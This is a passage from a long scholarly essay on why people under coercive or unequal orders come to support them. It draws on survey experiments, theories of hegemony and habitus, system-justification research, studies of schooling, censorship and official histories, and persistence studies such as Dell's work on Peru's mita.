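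The results from China are quite different. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. In list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%. They regard this as an upper limit, since some people will not trust even a list. But if the lists undercount support, the true figure could be higher. In either case, much of the declared support in both countries was real, at least in the sense that people expressed it when the survey gave them some protection.

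*Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang 2016) uses a national survey that happened to be under way in 2006 when the Chinese leadership purged Shanghai's party chief. After the purge, people in Shanghai expressed more support for the government when asked directly. Their answers to less obviously political questions, which the researchers used to infer what people really thought, suggested that actual support had fallen. That conclusion depends on how well the indirect questions measure private opinion. But fear is a natural explanation for why the two measures moved in opposite directions, and the gap was widest among people who had other sources of information and were vulnerable to punishment.

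All these studies measure how much adults conceal at a single point in time. To test Kuran's claim about generations, researchers would have to compare what parents conceal with what their children come to believe. Experiments on censorship, which change what people can find out, come closer to testing this.

The claim that silence misleads people about one another is easier to test. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh, at a time when a Saudi woman's working life depended heavily on her husband's consent. In anonymous answers, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers then told half the men the true figure, and 32% of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.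 A few months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home, although it was not clear that more of them had found one.

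## How people come to see their own subordination as right or natural

An anonymous survey can show that people sincerely support an order, but not why. Their support is harder to understand when the order harms them than when they gain from it. Several writers have argued that power itself produces this support by shaping what subordinates want and notice. They disagree about how this happens, and some of their accounts are much easier to test than others.

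### Consent and concessions

Antonio Gramsci, a leader of the Italian Communist Party, wrote most of his *Prison Notebooks* between 1929 and 1935 as a prisoner of Mussolini's regime. He wanted to know why workers in Western Europe had not followed Russia's workers into revolution. He argued that the ruling classes there relied not only on force but also on what he called hegemony, winning the consent of other classes through schools, churches and newspapers, which presented the rulers' outlook as common sense. They also gave up some of their immediate economic interests to keep that consent.

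Gramsci thought workers only partly accepted the ideas that justified their subordination. He wrote that a worker may have two conceptions of the world at once. One is implicit in what he does and connects him with the people he works beside. He has absorbed the other uncritically from the past, and he expresses it in words. On this account, a man might join a strike and still tell an interviewer that strikers are selfish. If the two conceptions conflict badly enough, he may be unable to act at all.

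Hegemony is hard to distinguish from a bargain because consent rests partly on concessions. If workers withdrew their support as soon as wages fell, although their teachers and newspapers still said the same things, they had probably consented because of the wages. Evidence that people who had little contact with schools, churches and newspapers consented as readily as everyone else would also count against Gramsci.

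### The mason's meal

Pierre Bourdieu put less weight on ideas. He did fieldwork in Algeria during its war of independence, much of it among the Kabyle, Berber-speaking farmers in the mountains east of Algiers, and used it in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972). He used the term habitus for the lasting dispositions, such as how they stand and what they hope for, that people acquire by growing up in particular conditions. A Kabyle girl learned to walk with her eyes lowered, and a boy learned to look other men in the face. Neither had to learn a theory about the sexes. People with poor chances come to expect little, and dismiss what they could not have had as not for the likes of them. When expectations fit chances this closely, the social order seems self-evident. Bourdieu called this condition doxa, in which "what is essential goes without saying because it comes without saying".

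Bourdieu uses the term "symbolic violence" for domination that people do not recognise as domination. One of his examples is the *khammes*, a sharecropper who kept about a fifth of the harvest. He was usually in debt to his landlord and had to keep renewing his contract unless another landlord paid off the debt. But a landlord who openly relied on the debt to keep his sharecropper would lose his neighbours' respect, so landlords gave their sharecroppers presents and treated them like relatives. Bourdieu reports that in some households the landlord's and sharecropper's children grew up together and did not discover their different positions until they were quite old.

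A scandal in about 1955 exposed a similar arrangement. When a Kabyle family had a house built, they customarily gave a meal in the mason's honour, which let everyone treat his work as part of an exchange of favours. One mason, who had learned his trade in France, went home without eating and asked for 200 francs in place of the meal, on top of his day's pay of 1,000. By putting a price on the meal, he openly treated it as part of his wages. Anyone who wanted to keep the custom now had to defend it. Bourdieu calls a defended custom orthodoxy, and thinks it never quite recovers the security of doxa, because anyone who defends a custom admits that people could disagree about it.

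However, if people had never thought of the meal as payment, the mason's request should have puzzled them. Their anger suggests they understood him immediately and had been tactfully avoiding the subject. Bourdieu himself describes the custom as a shared pretense, which is closer to Kuran's preference falsification than to doxa.

Another of Bourdieu's Algerian findings is better evidence. Kabyle farmers who had too little to do tended to call themselves unemployed, while farmers and herders in the south who worked about as little said they had an occupation. Kabylia had long sent men to France to work for wages, so its farmers had learned to think of a man without enough paid work as lacking something. The southerners had no obvious reason to hide their idleness, and they seem not to have thought of themselves as idle. Bourdieu's account would be hard to defend if people who had never encountered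 an alternative objected to their situation as often as people who had.

### Wants that fit the options

Some political scientists measured power by who won open disputes, and their critics added that powerful people can also keep disputes off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the powerful may even prevent people from having grievances, by shaping their wants and perceptions. He called this the third dimension of power.

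When power shapes what people want, nobody complains, so Lukes had to ask what people would have done without it. He relied on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company hardly took part in the debate, and Crenson thought its reputation alone discouraged people from raising the issue. The comparison is good evidence that U.S. Steel had power, but not that it changed what anyone wanted. People in Gary may have hated the smoke and kept quiet for fear of losing the mill. Lukes would be wrong about a particular case if people had held the grievance all along, as Scott thinks they usually do, or if similar people outside the company's influence wanted the same things.

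The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster thought Lukes was too quick to credit the powerful with shaping what people want. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides, without anyone deceiving him, that they are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preference" for a want that adjusts to what is possible without the person intending it. The adjustment relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach, so a subordinate group could become content without any effort by its rulers. The rulers gain from this contentment, but that does not show that they caused it.

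Someone may also prefer what she has because she has tried the alternative. A woman who has always lived in a village may say she prefers it to the city, then move to the city and come to prefer that. If she changes her mind again when she returns to the village, her preference is adapting to her options, but if she still prefers the city, she has learned something about it by living there.

The economist Amartya Sen often cites a survey taken in 1944 in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. It found that 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region. The widows may have become used to poor health, but they may also have thought it improper to complain to a stranger, or seen no point in doing so.

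A better test is to change what people can expect and see whether their wants change too. India reserves some village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal officials assigned the reserved posts at random. Lori Beaman and colleagues (2012) surveyed 495 villages there. The gap between parents' ambitions for their sons and for their daughters was 25% smaller in villages that had had a woman leader for two terms than in villages that had never had one, and the gap between boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller. Elster's account would have looked weaker if these ambitions had stayed the same. But the girls may simply have learned that women could lead, and the results do not show whether they had previously lowered their ambitions to fit what seemed possible.

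### Do the poor defend the system more?

In *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* (1994), Jost and Banaji turned ideas of this kind into a psychological theory. Psychologists already knew that people like to justify themselves and their own groups. Jost and Banaji proposed that people also want to justify the social system they live in, even at the expense of their own interests. These motives agree for people at the top but conflict for people at the bottom, because calling the system fair implies that they deserve their low position. Jost counts La Boétie as a forerunner of the theory, in a passage reproduced in *Jost introduces system justification theory* (2023).

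The strongest version of the theory relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A poor woman may think that the system harms her and that she helps sustain it by putting up with it. She can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair. People who lose the most under the system should feel the most discomfort, and so should defend it most strongly. Psychologists call this prediction the status-legitimacy hypothesis.

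Using four national surveys in the United States, Jost, Pelham and colleagues (2001) found that people on low incomes and African Americans were more likely than others to consider economic inequality legitimate and necessary. They were also more likely to accept limits on the right of citizens and the press to criticise the government, although someone can favour such limits without thinking their own poverty is fair.

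The pattern mostly disappeared in a much larger set of data. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, analysed two series of American surveys and the World Values Survey, covering 151,794 people. On average, people of lower status usually saw the system as less legitimate than others did, or as about equally legitimate. The hypothesis was not supported even when the analysis took account of inequality and civil liberties, which might be expected to increase dissonance.

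Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, then asked 12,788 people in 30 countries, most of them students, to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder from the worst off in their country to the best off. People on the top rung saw the system as more legitimate than people on the bottom rung did, by 15% of the legitimacy scale. The study tested eight conditions that might reverse this result. One was whether people felt they helped keep society unequal, which is very close to the thought that is supposed to cause the dissonance. Some of the conditions weakened the link between status and legitimacy, but none reversed it.

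People who are content may rate both their society and their own position more highly, so self-rated status is a doubtful guide to actual position. Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore also looked at income and education in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*. They used data from 24,009 members of an online panel in 42 countries, who rated their agreement with four statements, such as that everyone in their country has "a fair shot at wealth and happiness". Richer and better-educated people agreed slightly more, with coefficients of .06 for both income and education. Income, education, age and gender together explained only about 1% of the variation in answers. Self-rated status had a much larger coefficient of .43, and life satisfaction mediated about 28% of that effect in the researchers' model.

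In several countries, including Peru, Pakistan and Kenya, people with less income or education did defend the system more, contrary to the average result. *Across borders and time*, Valdes's thesis, reports weak and inconsistent signs of the same pattern in China. The four statements may also partly measure approval of the current government, since people on both the left and the right agreed with them more when their own side was in power.

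Poorer people may also defend one arrangement without defending the whole system. In a New Zealand sample of 6,162 people, Asians and Pacific Islanders considered relations between ethnic groups fairer than Europeans did. But they did not support the political system more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least.

All these results compare people of higher and lower status; they do not measure how many people in either group approve. If 60% of the poor and 80% of the rich thought their society fair, the status-legitimacy hypothesis would be false, although most of the poor would still approve. In both cross-national studies, though, the average answer was unfavourable. Valdes and colleagues' participants averaged about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. On Brandt and colleagues' main scale, which runs from −3 to +3, the average was −0.64. A gap of 15% of the scale would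 put people on the bottom rung at about −1.15 and those on the top rung at about −0.24, so even the best-off would give a slightly unfavourable answer on average.

These samples consist of students and internet users, with few of the world's poorest people and nobody living under anything like Virginia's slave code. They are good evidence against a general rule that the people who lose most from a system defend it most strongly, but much weaker evidence about what a child born into slavery would have thought.

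The evidence for the theory is stronger in tests that do not ask for opinions. Essien and colleagues analysed data from 715,721 online participants in 14 countries, including results from implicit tests, which measure how quickly people pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. Members of disadvantaged groups tended to favour the advantaged group on these tests. This may reflect the habits of perception that Bourdieu described, but people can also make an association quickly because they have met it often, even if they reject it.

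### Hope as an explanation

Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2018) argue in *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* that psychologists can explain disadvantaged people's support for a social system without a special motive to defend it. Their alternative starts from people's attachment to groups. A poor citizen may defend her country's institutions because she is proud of the country, or because people like her are expected to. She may also support the existing rules because she hopes her group will rise under them.

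The two theories disagree about disadvantaged people who identify strongly with their own group. Jost expected them to defend the system less than other members of the group, because loyalty to the group conflicts with support for the system. Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears expect them to defend it more, as long as the ranking of groups seems stable and legitimate.

*The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 84 papers covering 395,855 people. In high-status groups, people who identified more with a group defended the system somewhat more, with a correlation of about .19. In low-status groups, the correlation was about .01, so on average identification was almost unrelated to defending the system. A positive link appeared in low-status groups where the ranking was stable or legitimate, as the social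 identity account predicts. But this is weak support for the account, because people who consider a ranking legitimate already largely justify it. Four of the five researchers had helped develop the account they were testing.

Experiments give more direct evidence about hope. *Why do women support socio-economic systems that favour men more?* (2021) pooled three experiments with 1,100 women in total. Women who identified strongly with other women supported an economic system that favours men, but mostly when they were hopeful about future equality. The experiments provided no consistent evidence for Jost's separate motive. Hope of this kind could also help explain why the promise of a higher rebirth might reconcile someone to a low caste. It cannot explain support from people who expect their position never to improve.

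### Whom ruling ideas persuade

Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980) that a society's dominant ideas mainly influence its rulers. In medieval Europe, they said, the Church's teaching on marriage helped landed families control inheritance and keep their estates together. Peasants had no estates to protect and often knew little of the doctrine. They worked for their lords to survive, and the three thought economic necessity was also the main thing that kept people working under capitalism.

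In a 1970 review of surveys in Britain and the United States, Michael Mann found that workers often agreed with general statements that favoured the existing order, but disagreed when a question touched on their own lives. People higher up gave more consistent answers. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) describes a related difference in the United States, where people of low status were more likely than those of high status to notice a gap between what the system promises and what it delivers.

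Mann found that workers repeat the official view in general terms and reject it in particular cases, but this does not settle the argument, because Gramsci's account would lead us to expect it. The more recent surveys do not fully support Abercrombie, Hill and Turner either. If the prevailing ideas persuaded mainly the people at the top, we would expect the top and bottom of the ladder to differ by much more than 15% of the scale.

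The Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn held that ideology shapes people's beliefs about what exists and what is possible, as well as what is good. A survey that measured only whether people think society is fair would miss the resignation of a peasant who despises his lord but accepts that he will always have one. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner could answer that the peasant is probably right about his prospects, and that an accurate belief can be explained without ideology. To decide between these explanations, we would need cases in which people had a real chance of change and nothing to fear from trying, but still failed to see that chance.

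Ideas that justify an elite's rule may help keep everyone else subordinate even if they persuade only the elite. An elite that is sure of its right to rule will probably punish rebels more readily than one that has doubts, and lose fewer members to the other side.

### Can a claim of false belief be wrong?

Jost's *Negative Illusions* defines false consciousness as holding false beliefs that are contrary to one's social interest and help to keep oneself or one's group at a disadvantage. Critics say that nobody could refute a claim of this kind, because the theorist takes protest as evidence that subordinates have seen through the system and silence as evidence that it has deceived them.

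Some theorists do argue like this, but they do not have to. Many of the beliefs that keep people subordinate concern facts. The Bambara belief that the clitoris is dangerous is false, whatever anyone thinks about genital cutting. Gates, Bossen and Brown checked the saying "no footbinding, no marriage" against the marriages of thousands of women. The status-legitimacy hypothesis made a definite prediction, which mostly failed. Its defenders can still look for special conditions in which it holds. Jost and his colleagues named some in advance, including high inequality and extensive civil liberties, but researchers who tested them found little support for the hypothesis. A condition found only by searching through the exceptions would deserve much less confidence until it had correctly predicted something new.

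It is harder to show that someone is mistaken in thinking her position right. A critic may trace the belief to her upbringing, as Mill did, but people also learn true things from their upbringing. Lukes's test is to ask what she would think if she were free from the power over her and knew the alternatives. Researchers can sometimes estimate this by comparing similar people in different situations, as in West Bengal. Often they can only guess, and they may assume she would agree with them.

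The charge of condescension is strongest here. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women from a Muslim community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore veils outside the home. They complained that the veil was uncomfortable and that seclusion had limited their education. But they also valued the standing these practices gave them, and they knew the consequences of defying them. An outsider who saw only their compliance might have called them deceived, which would have been disrespectful and wrong about what they believed.

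It is not condescending to say that someone is mistaken if there is evidence for it and the same standard applies to everyone. Jost's definition of false consciousness does not quite apply the same standard to everyone, because it leaves out false beliefs that serve the believer's own interests. It therefore excludes the slaveholders who claimed that slavery benefited the enslaved, even though their false belief helped to keep slavery going.

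## What schools, censors and official histories pass on

Most of the processes described so far can happen without anyone planning them. Parents bound their daughters' feet because other parents did, and people hide their opinions because their neighbours do. But rulers also try to decide what the next generation will believe. They choose what children learn, block information, and sponsor accounts of the past that leave out how their power began.

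### Schools built for obedience

State-controlled primary schooling typically appeared about a century before democracy. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found this in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), which used data on 109 countries over 200 years to test the common assumption that governments built schools because voters wanted them. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most people already had access to a primary school by then, and on average democracy did little to raise enrolment.

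Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that rulers turned to schools when they feared the people. A revolt or civil war convinced them that soldiers alone could not keep order, and they hoped that children who learned to respect authority would not rebel as adults. She found that Chile's government expanded primary schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled in the civil war of 1859.

That pattern has other possible explanations. A government may build schools in a rebel province to placate it as well as to discipline it. Other scholars put more weight on competition between churches, industry's need for skilled workers, or armies' need for literate recruits. The theory also fits less well where local taxpayers founded and ran the schools, as they did in much of the northern United States.

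Fear of revolt has also led rulers to keep people away from books. After slaves in South Carolina rebelled in 1739, the colony made it an offence to teach a slave to write. Planters wanted labour from their slaves and cared little about their loyalty, and a slave who could write could forge a pass. Paglayan's argument therefore seems to hold only where rulers want the people they fear to be loyal subjects and expect to control what those people read.

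### What pupils took from their lessons

Rulers may build schools to teach obedience and still fail. It is usually hard to tell whether they succeed, because governments tend to change the curriculum when much else is changing too. China's reform of its high-school politics course was an exception. Provinces introduced new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only for pupils just starting high school, so two pupils in the same province who started a year apart could study different books.

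In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this to separate the effect of the books from differences between provinces and year groups. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. The new books said that the government's authority rests on the rule of law, that political participation is orderly only under the Communist Party's leadership, and that markets left alone cause instability.

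Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These views shifted by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentiles. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so they had not become more trusting overall. For the median question, about 8 in 100 students who would otherwise have disagreed with the government's view came to share it.

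The students' answers varied widely, and the most common answer about local government was the same whether they had used the old or the new books, which suggests they weren't only repeating what they were supposed to say. Students who had used the new books may have called China more democratic partly because they had learned more facts about elections. The word "election" appears twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and these students were more likely to know that villages elect their heads.

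The new books were less successful on other subjects. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change significantly, and their concern for the environment may have fallen slightly. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey, so the researchers later questioned 347 students who had not. Among these students, the effects were in the same direction as in the original survey for 8 of the 12 groups of questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because chance alone would produce at least 8 matches about one time in five.

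These students had left school at most four years earlier. Germans who grew up under the Nazis provide evidence over a much longer period. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering about 5,300 people in 264 towns. One question was whether Jews try to exploit their victim status for financial gain. More than 50 years after the regime fell, people who had grown up under it were two to three times as likely as the population at large to give extreme answers to a whole set of such questions.

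Older Germans had heard the same broadcasts as adults but were less antisemitic, which suggests that the age at which people heard the message mattered. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling probably had more effect than radio or cinema. But the Hitler Youth reached the same children at the same ages, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the schools. The effect was largest among people born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, where many children presumably heard the same views at home as at school.

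### When parents push back

German-speaking parents in the American Midwest and their state governments wanted children to learn different things. Schools in many towns there taught partly in German until the United States entered the First World War. In 1919, Ohio and Indiana banned German from their elementary schools, including private ones, while neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky did not. Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, followed the children of German immigrants on both sides of these borders into adulthood and compared those young enough to be affected by the bans with those who had already left school.

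The ban seems to have strengthened the children's German identity. In the 2016 version of the study, Fouka estimated that those affected were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American, and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more German names, a difference she compares to choosing Adelbert over Ted. The reaction was stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population and where more of them were Lutherans, whose church had run many German-language schools. It was weaker or reversed among children with only one German parent.

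A model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, on whose work Fouka draws, can produce the same pattern. Let *d* be the chance that parents pass on their culture at home, and *q* the chance that a child who does not learn it at home picks it up from school or neighbours. The chance that the child ends up sharing it is then:

*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

Suppose parents value this outcome at *V*, and teaching at home takes effort worth *d*²/2. Their best choice is *d* = *V*(1 − *q*), so they teach more at home when the child will learn less elsewhere. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if a ban lowers *q* by 20 percentage points. *V* is 0.9 for strongly attached parents and 0.4 for weakly attached ones.

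| Parents' attachment | German neighbours | *q* before and after the ban | Children who share the culture before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Few | 30%, 10% | 74% | 83% |
| Strong | Many | 60%, 40% | 74% | 72% |
| Weak | Few | 30%, 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Weak | Many | 60%, 40% | 66% | 54% |

In most cases parents replace only part of what the school has stopped providing, so the ban works. It backfires when parents care a great deal and cannot leave the job to neighbours. In slides from a later talk, Fouka (2023) presents changes in the numbers of schools, teachers and Sunday-school pupils between 1916 and 1921 as direct evidence that parents replaced the lost lessons. The ban may also have raised *V* by insulting parents, an effect the table leaves out.

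The children may have been reacting to more than the school law. Mobs attacked German-Americans during the war, and classmates may have bullied German children more in the states that banned the language. A broader study of English-only laws, summarised by SIOE, a society of institutional economists, found very little average effect on immigrant children's fluency, schooling or army service. The two results are compatible because Fouka studied a single group with strong institutions of its own, and looked at men who volunteered for a war in which most Americans who served were conscripts.

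Parents' views could explain much of the difference between these cases. Nazi teaching worked best where families already agreed with it. Few Chinese parents would have had a reason to contradict a textbook on state-owned companies, whereas the German-Americans had a language to defend and churches where they could do so.

How long a policy lasts may also matter. The Supreme Court struck down such laws for private schools in 1923, so the bans lasted only about four years. Fouka lists nineteenth-century France among the places where language policy did make the population more uniform. French schools also punished children for speaking regional languages, but the state continued the policy for generations, and a Breton who learned French could get a government job. Nobody has tested these conditions against one another, and the studies measure different outcomes, such as trust in the police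 and choice of spouse, one of which can change without the other.

### Free access that few people used

A government may not need to persuade people if they do not look for other information. China blocks many foreign news sites, but software that gets round the block is cheap, and no law explicitly regulated its use when Chen and Yang (2019) began the experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. In 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used such software. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest a good version free for 18 months.

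Only 55% of the students who received just a free tool for getting around the censor activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account in the same draw activated theirs. Fewer than 5% of the tool's active users regularly read foreign news. Free access alone made almost no difference to what these students knew about politics.

Some of the students also received encouragement for four months. The first step, newsletters describing the blocked sites, had little effect. The students were then offered four quizzes that paid $2.50 for each correct answer, and the answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They began reading the paper and kept reading it after the payments stopped. A year later, about 23% of them paid to keep the software, compared with less than 1% of students who had never had it.

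Reading changed their opinions considerably. Chen and Yang report that the encouraged students rated their trust in the central government about 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to protest. Their judgment did not improve on every subject, and their average forecast for the Shanghai stock index at the end of 2017 was less accurate than the other students'. They guessed about 3,046 and the other students about 3,364, while the index ended the year at 3,307.

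Fear does not seem to explain why so few students looked at foreign news without encouragement, because small payments were enough to change their behaviour. Most of them also used the software to view pornography at least once, even though they knew the researchers were logging their browsing. This is only partial evidence, because being caught with political news could have worse consequences than embarrassment. Chen and Yang think the main reason was that students underestimated how much they would learn. Those who had read foreign news for a while came to value it more, though habit could also explain why they continued.

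Making people less curious has different effects from changing what they believe. If a textbook persuades a student that officials are honest, evidence of corruption might change her mind. A student who thinks foreign news isn't worth reading may never hear of a particular scandal, so she has no opinion about it and can't ask a friend about it. When one student learned of a censored event, a roommate's chance of answering a question about it rose by only about 13 percentage points. Such an event is close to what Kuran meant by an unthought alternative, but these students could have learned of it with a few minutes' reading.

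The censor's power therefore depends on people remaining uninterested. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving every student free access raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on hidden offshore wealth, by only 3 percentage points. Giving every student the encouragement as well raised it by about another 30 points, to 98%. In practice the authorities would probably intervene long before knowledge spread that far.

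Chen and Yang conclude that the regime "fosters an environment" in which people do not demand such information. Their experiment shows that demand was low and easy to raise, but not that censorship had lowered it. They gave no quizzes in a country with a free press, where many students also ignore serious foreign news, so they could not estimate how much of the indifference censorship caused.

### How an order's beginning drops out of the record

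A social order looks less like a choice once people forget that anyone chose it. Berger and Luckmann thought this forgetting happened by itself as the founders died, but people can also encourage it. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot identified four points at which silences enter history. The table applies them to slavery in the American South.

| Point | How a silence can enter | In the American South |
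|---|---|---|
| Making sources | Some people leave records and others cannot | Planters kept ledgers and letters, while many states banned teaching slaves to read or write |
| Making archives | Someone decides which records to keep | The Southern Historical Society, founded in 1869, collected Confederate papers |
| Making narratives | A writer decides which records to use | Confederate leaders published their own explanations of the war |
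| Deciding what matters | People choose which accounts to teach and commemorate | Committees approved textbooks and raised money for monuments |

Trouillot's main example was the Haitian Revolution. In 1790, a French colonist named La Barre wrote to his wife that the slaves were calm and obedient and that a revolt was impossible. The next year they began the revolt that ended slavery in the colony and led to Haiti's independence. Trouillot argued that Europeans who could not imagine slaves planning a revolution kept looking for other causes, such as outside agitators. Later historians of the age of revolutions often left Haiti out. In his view, a writer can silence an event without lying about it, by using categories that leave no place for it.

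Omissions from history are easier to undo when they occur in textbooks than when they occur in the original records. Any reader who reaches the archive can restore a slave's written testimony that textbooks left out, but historians can only infer what a slave thought if nobody wrote it down.

### The Lost Cause in Southern classrooms

The Lost Cause is the account of the American Civil War that many white Southerners adopted after losing it. It holds that the Confederate states fought for states' rights, not slavery, that slavery was mostly kind, and that the South lost only because it was outnumbered. The name comes from an 1866 book by the Virginia journalist Edward Pollard.

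Confederate leaders had given a different reason when the war began. Mississippi's 1861 declaration of secession described the state's position as "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". The Confederacy's vice-president, Alexander Stephens, said the same year that the new government rested on the inequality of the races, and that slavery was the black man's "natural and normal condition". After the defeat, he wrote a long constitutional history in which he argued that the real quarrel had been over the powers of central government.

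Women's and veterans' groups carried this account into schools. The United Daughters of the Confederacy, founded in 1894, ran essay contests, gave books to libraries and pressed school boards to drop histories it disliked. Its former historian general, Mildred Rutherford, wrote *A Measuring Rod to Test Text Books*, which a committee of Confederate veterans endorsed in 1919. It told schools to reject any book that said the South had fought to keep its slaves or that called slaveholders cruel. It also told librarians to write "Unjust to the South" on the title pages of such books.

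Most Southern states chose textbooks centrally, so campaigners needed to persuade only a few officials, and publishers who wanted to sell there had a reason to avoid offending them. The effects were still visible in 1957, when Virginia introduced a state-commissioned seventh-grade history which said that the life of its slaves had been "generally happy". Some schools were still using the book in the 1970s. Throughout this period, the state's published laws included the assembly's 1705 code, which provided for dismembering runaways.

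The campaign changed what textbooks said, but its effect on readers is harder to determine. In a 2011 survey by the Pew Research Center, 48% of Americans said that the war had been mainly about states' rights and 38% that it had been mainly about slavery. The overall result fits the Lost Cause account, but 60% of those under 30 chose states' rights, while people over 65, who had been at school when the books were in use, were the only age group more likely to choose slavery. Most of them had not gone to school in the South, so the survey is a poor test of Southern textbooks' influence, and it gives little support to the claim that those books explain what Americans believe today.

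Black Southerners had reason to doubt the official account, and some had grandparents who could contradict it. The historian Carter G. Woodson, whose parents had been slaves, wrote textbooks for black schools and in 1926 started Negro History Week. Jarvis Givens describes in *Fugitive Pedagogy* (2021) how Tessie McGee, who taught history at a black school in Louisiana in 1933, kept the state's lesson outline on her desk and one of Woodson's books in her lap. She read to the class from the book, and when the principal came in she looked up and continued from the outline.

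## How long the effects of coercive orders last

The defence of slavery in Virginia's later textbooks is an example of persistence, which means that an institution's effects on behaviour, attitudes or wealth continue, often after the institution has ended. Economists and political scientists usually look for persistence by comparing places. If the districts that a forced-labour system covered are poorer today than those it did not, forced labour may be the cause.

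Rulers did not choose those districts at random, however, and may have chosen places that were already poor. Researchers can adjust for known differences, such as altitude, and compare only places on either side of an old border, which probably had much in common before the border existed. They then test whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would often produce. By convention, they call the difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which means that a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the old institution had no effect.

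This method measures the lasting effects of a coercive order, not how people saw the order while they lived under it. For example, a district can stay poor for centuries because of forced labour that everyone there recognised as forced.

### Forced labour in the Andes

Peru seems to be a case of this. In 1573, the Spanish began requiring each of more than 200 indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of its adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some conscripts travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages too low to live on. The system, called the *mita*, lasted until 1812. Communities outside its boundary were exempt.

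*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compared districts on either side of a stretch of this boundary in southern Peru, where altitude and ethnic make-up are nearly the same on both sides. Spanish officials had assessed both sides for tax at almost the same rate just before the *mita* began, so neither side was obviously richer. In 2001, households inside the old boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside. In 2005, children inside it were about 6 percentage points more likely to be stunted, in a region where 40% of children were stunted.

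The result for childhood stunting is firmer than the one for household consumption because it comes from a census of schoolchildren's heights that covered about four times as many districts as the household survey. With Dell's most flexible controls for latitude and longitude, the gap in consumption stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. For stunting, 11 of her 12 main estimates were significant at the looser 10% level or better.

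Her explanation for the gap begins with land. Haciendas, large estates with attached workers, competed with the mines for labour, so the government kept them out of the *mita* districts. In 1689, those districts had about 11 fewer haciendas each than they would otherwise have had. Hacienda owners later lobbied for roads, and paved roads now reach 40% of the districts outside the boundary but only 18% of those inside. Soon after the *mita* ended, the state abolished communal landholding inside the boundary but didn't give peasants titles they could enforce. Aspiring landowners took much of the land through the courts or by violence. Farmers inside the boundary are still less likely than those outside to sell any of their crops.

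None of these causes depends on what anyone believes, and they faded at different rates. The *mita* seems to have reduced literacy in 1876 and years of schooling in 1940, but there is little sign of a gap in schooling today, now that nearly all Peruvian children go to school. There is no gap in local roads either, perhaps because a World Bank programme has been building them in neglected areas since 1997. A gap remains in the regional roads that connect towns.

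Many people who lived under the *mita* objected to it. Men fled to escape service, although they lost their land and faced severe punishment if caught. In parish reports from 1689, 52.5% of people in 14 districts outside the *mita* boundary were descended from people the state had not assigned to live there, compared with 35% in 15 districts inside. Peasants in the former *mita* districts were still rebelling in the 1910s and 1920s, by then over land. The flight complicates the result, because the strongest or most skilled people may have been the most likely to leave, and Dell did not have the data to check this.

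The 25% gap is the difference between the legacies of two coercive orders, because many peasants outside the boundary worked on haciendas that they could not easily leave. It therefore doesn't measure how much either order harmed people compared with having secure farms of their own.

### How fast a difference fades

A road can outlast the people who built it, but an attitude survives only if each generation learns it. Suppose that a fraction *r* of a difference between two places passes from each generation to the next, and nothing adds to it. After *n* generations, the share left is:

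remaining share = *r*ⁿ

| Share passed on each time (*r*) | Left after 5 generations | Left after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
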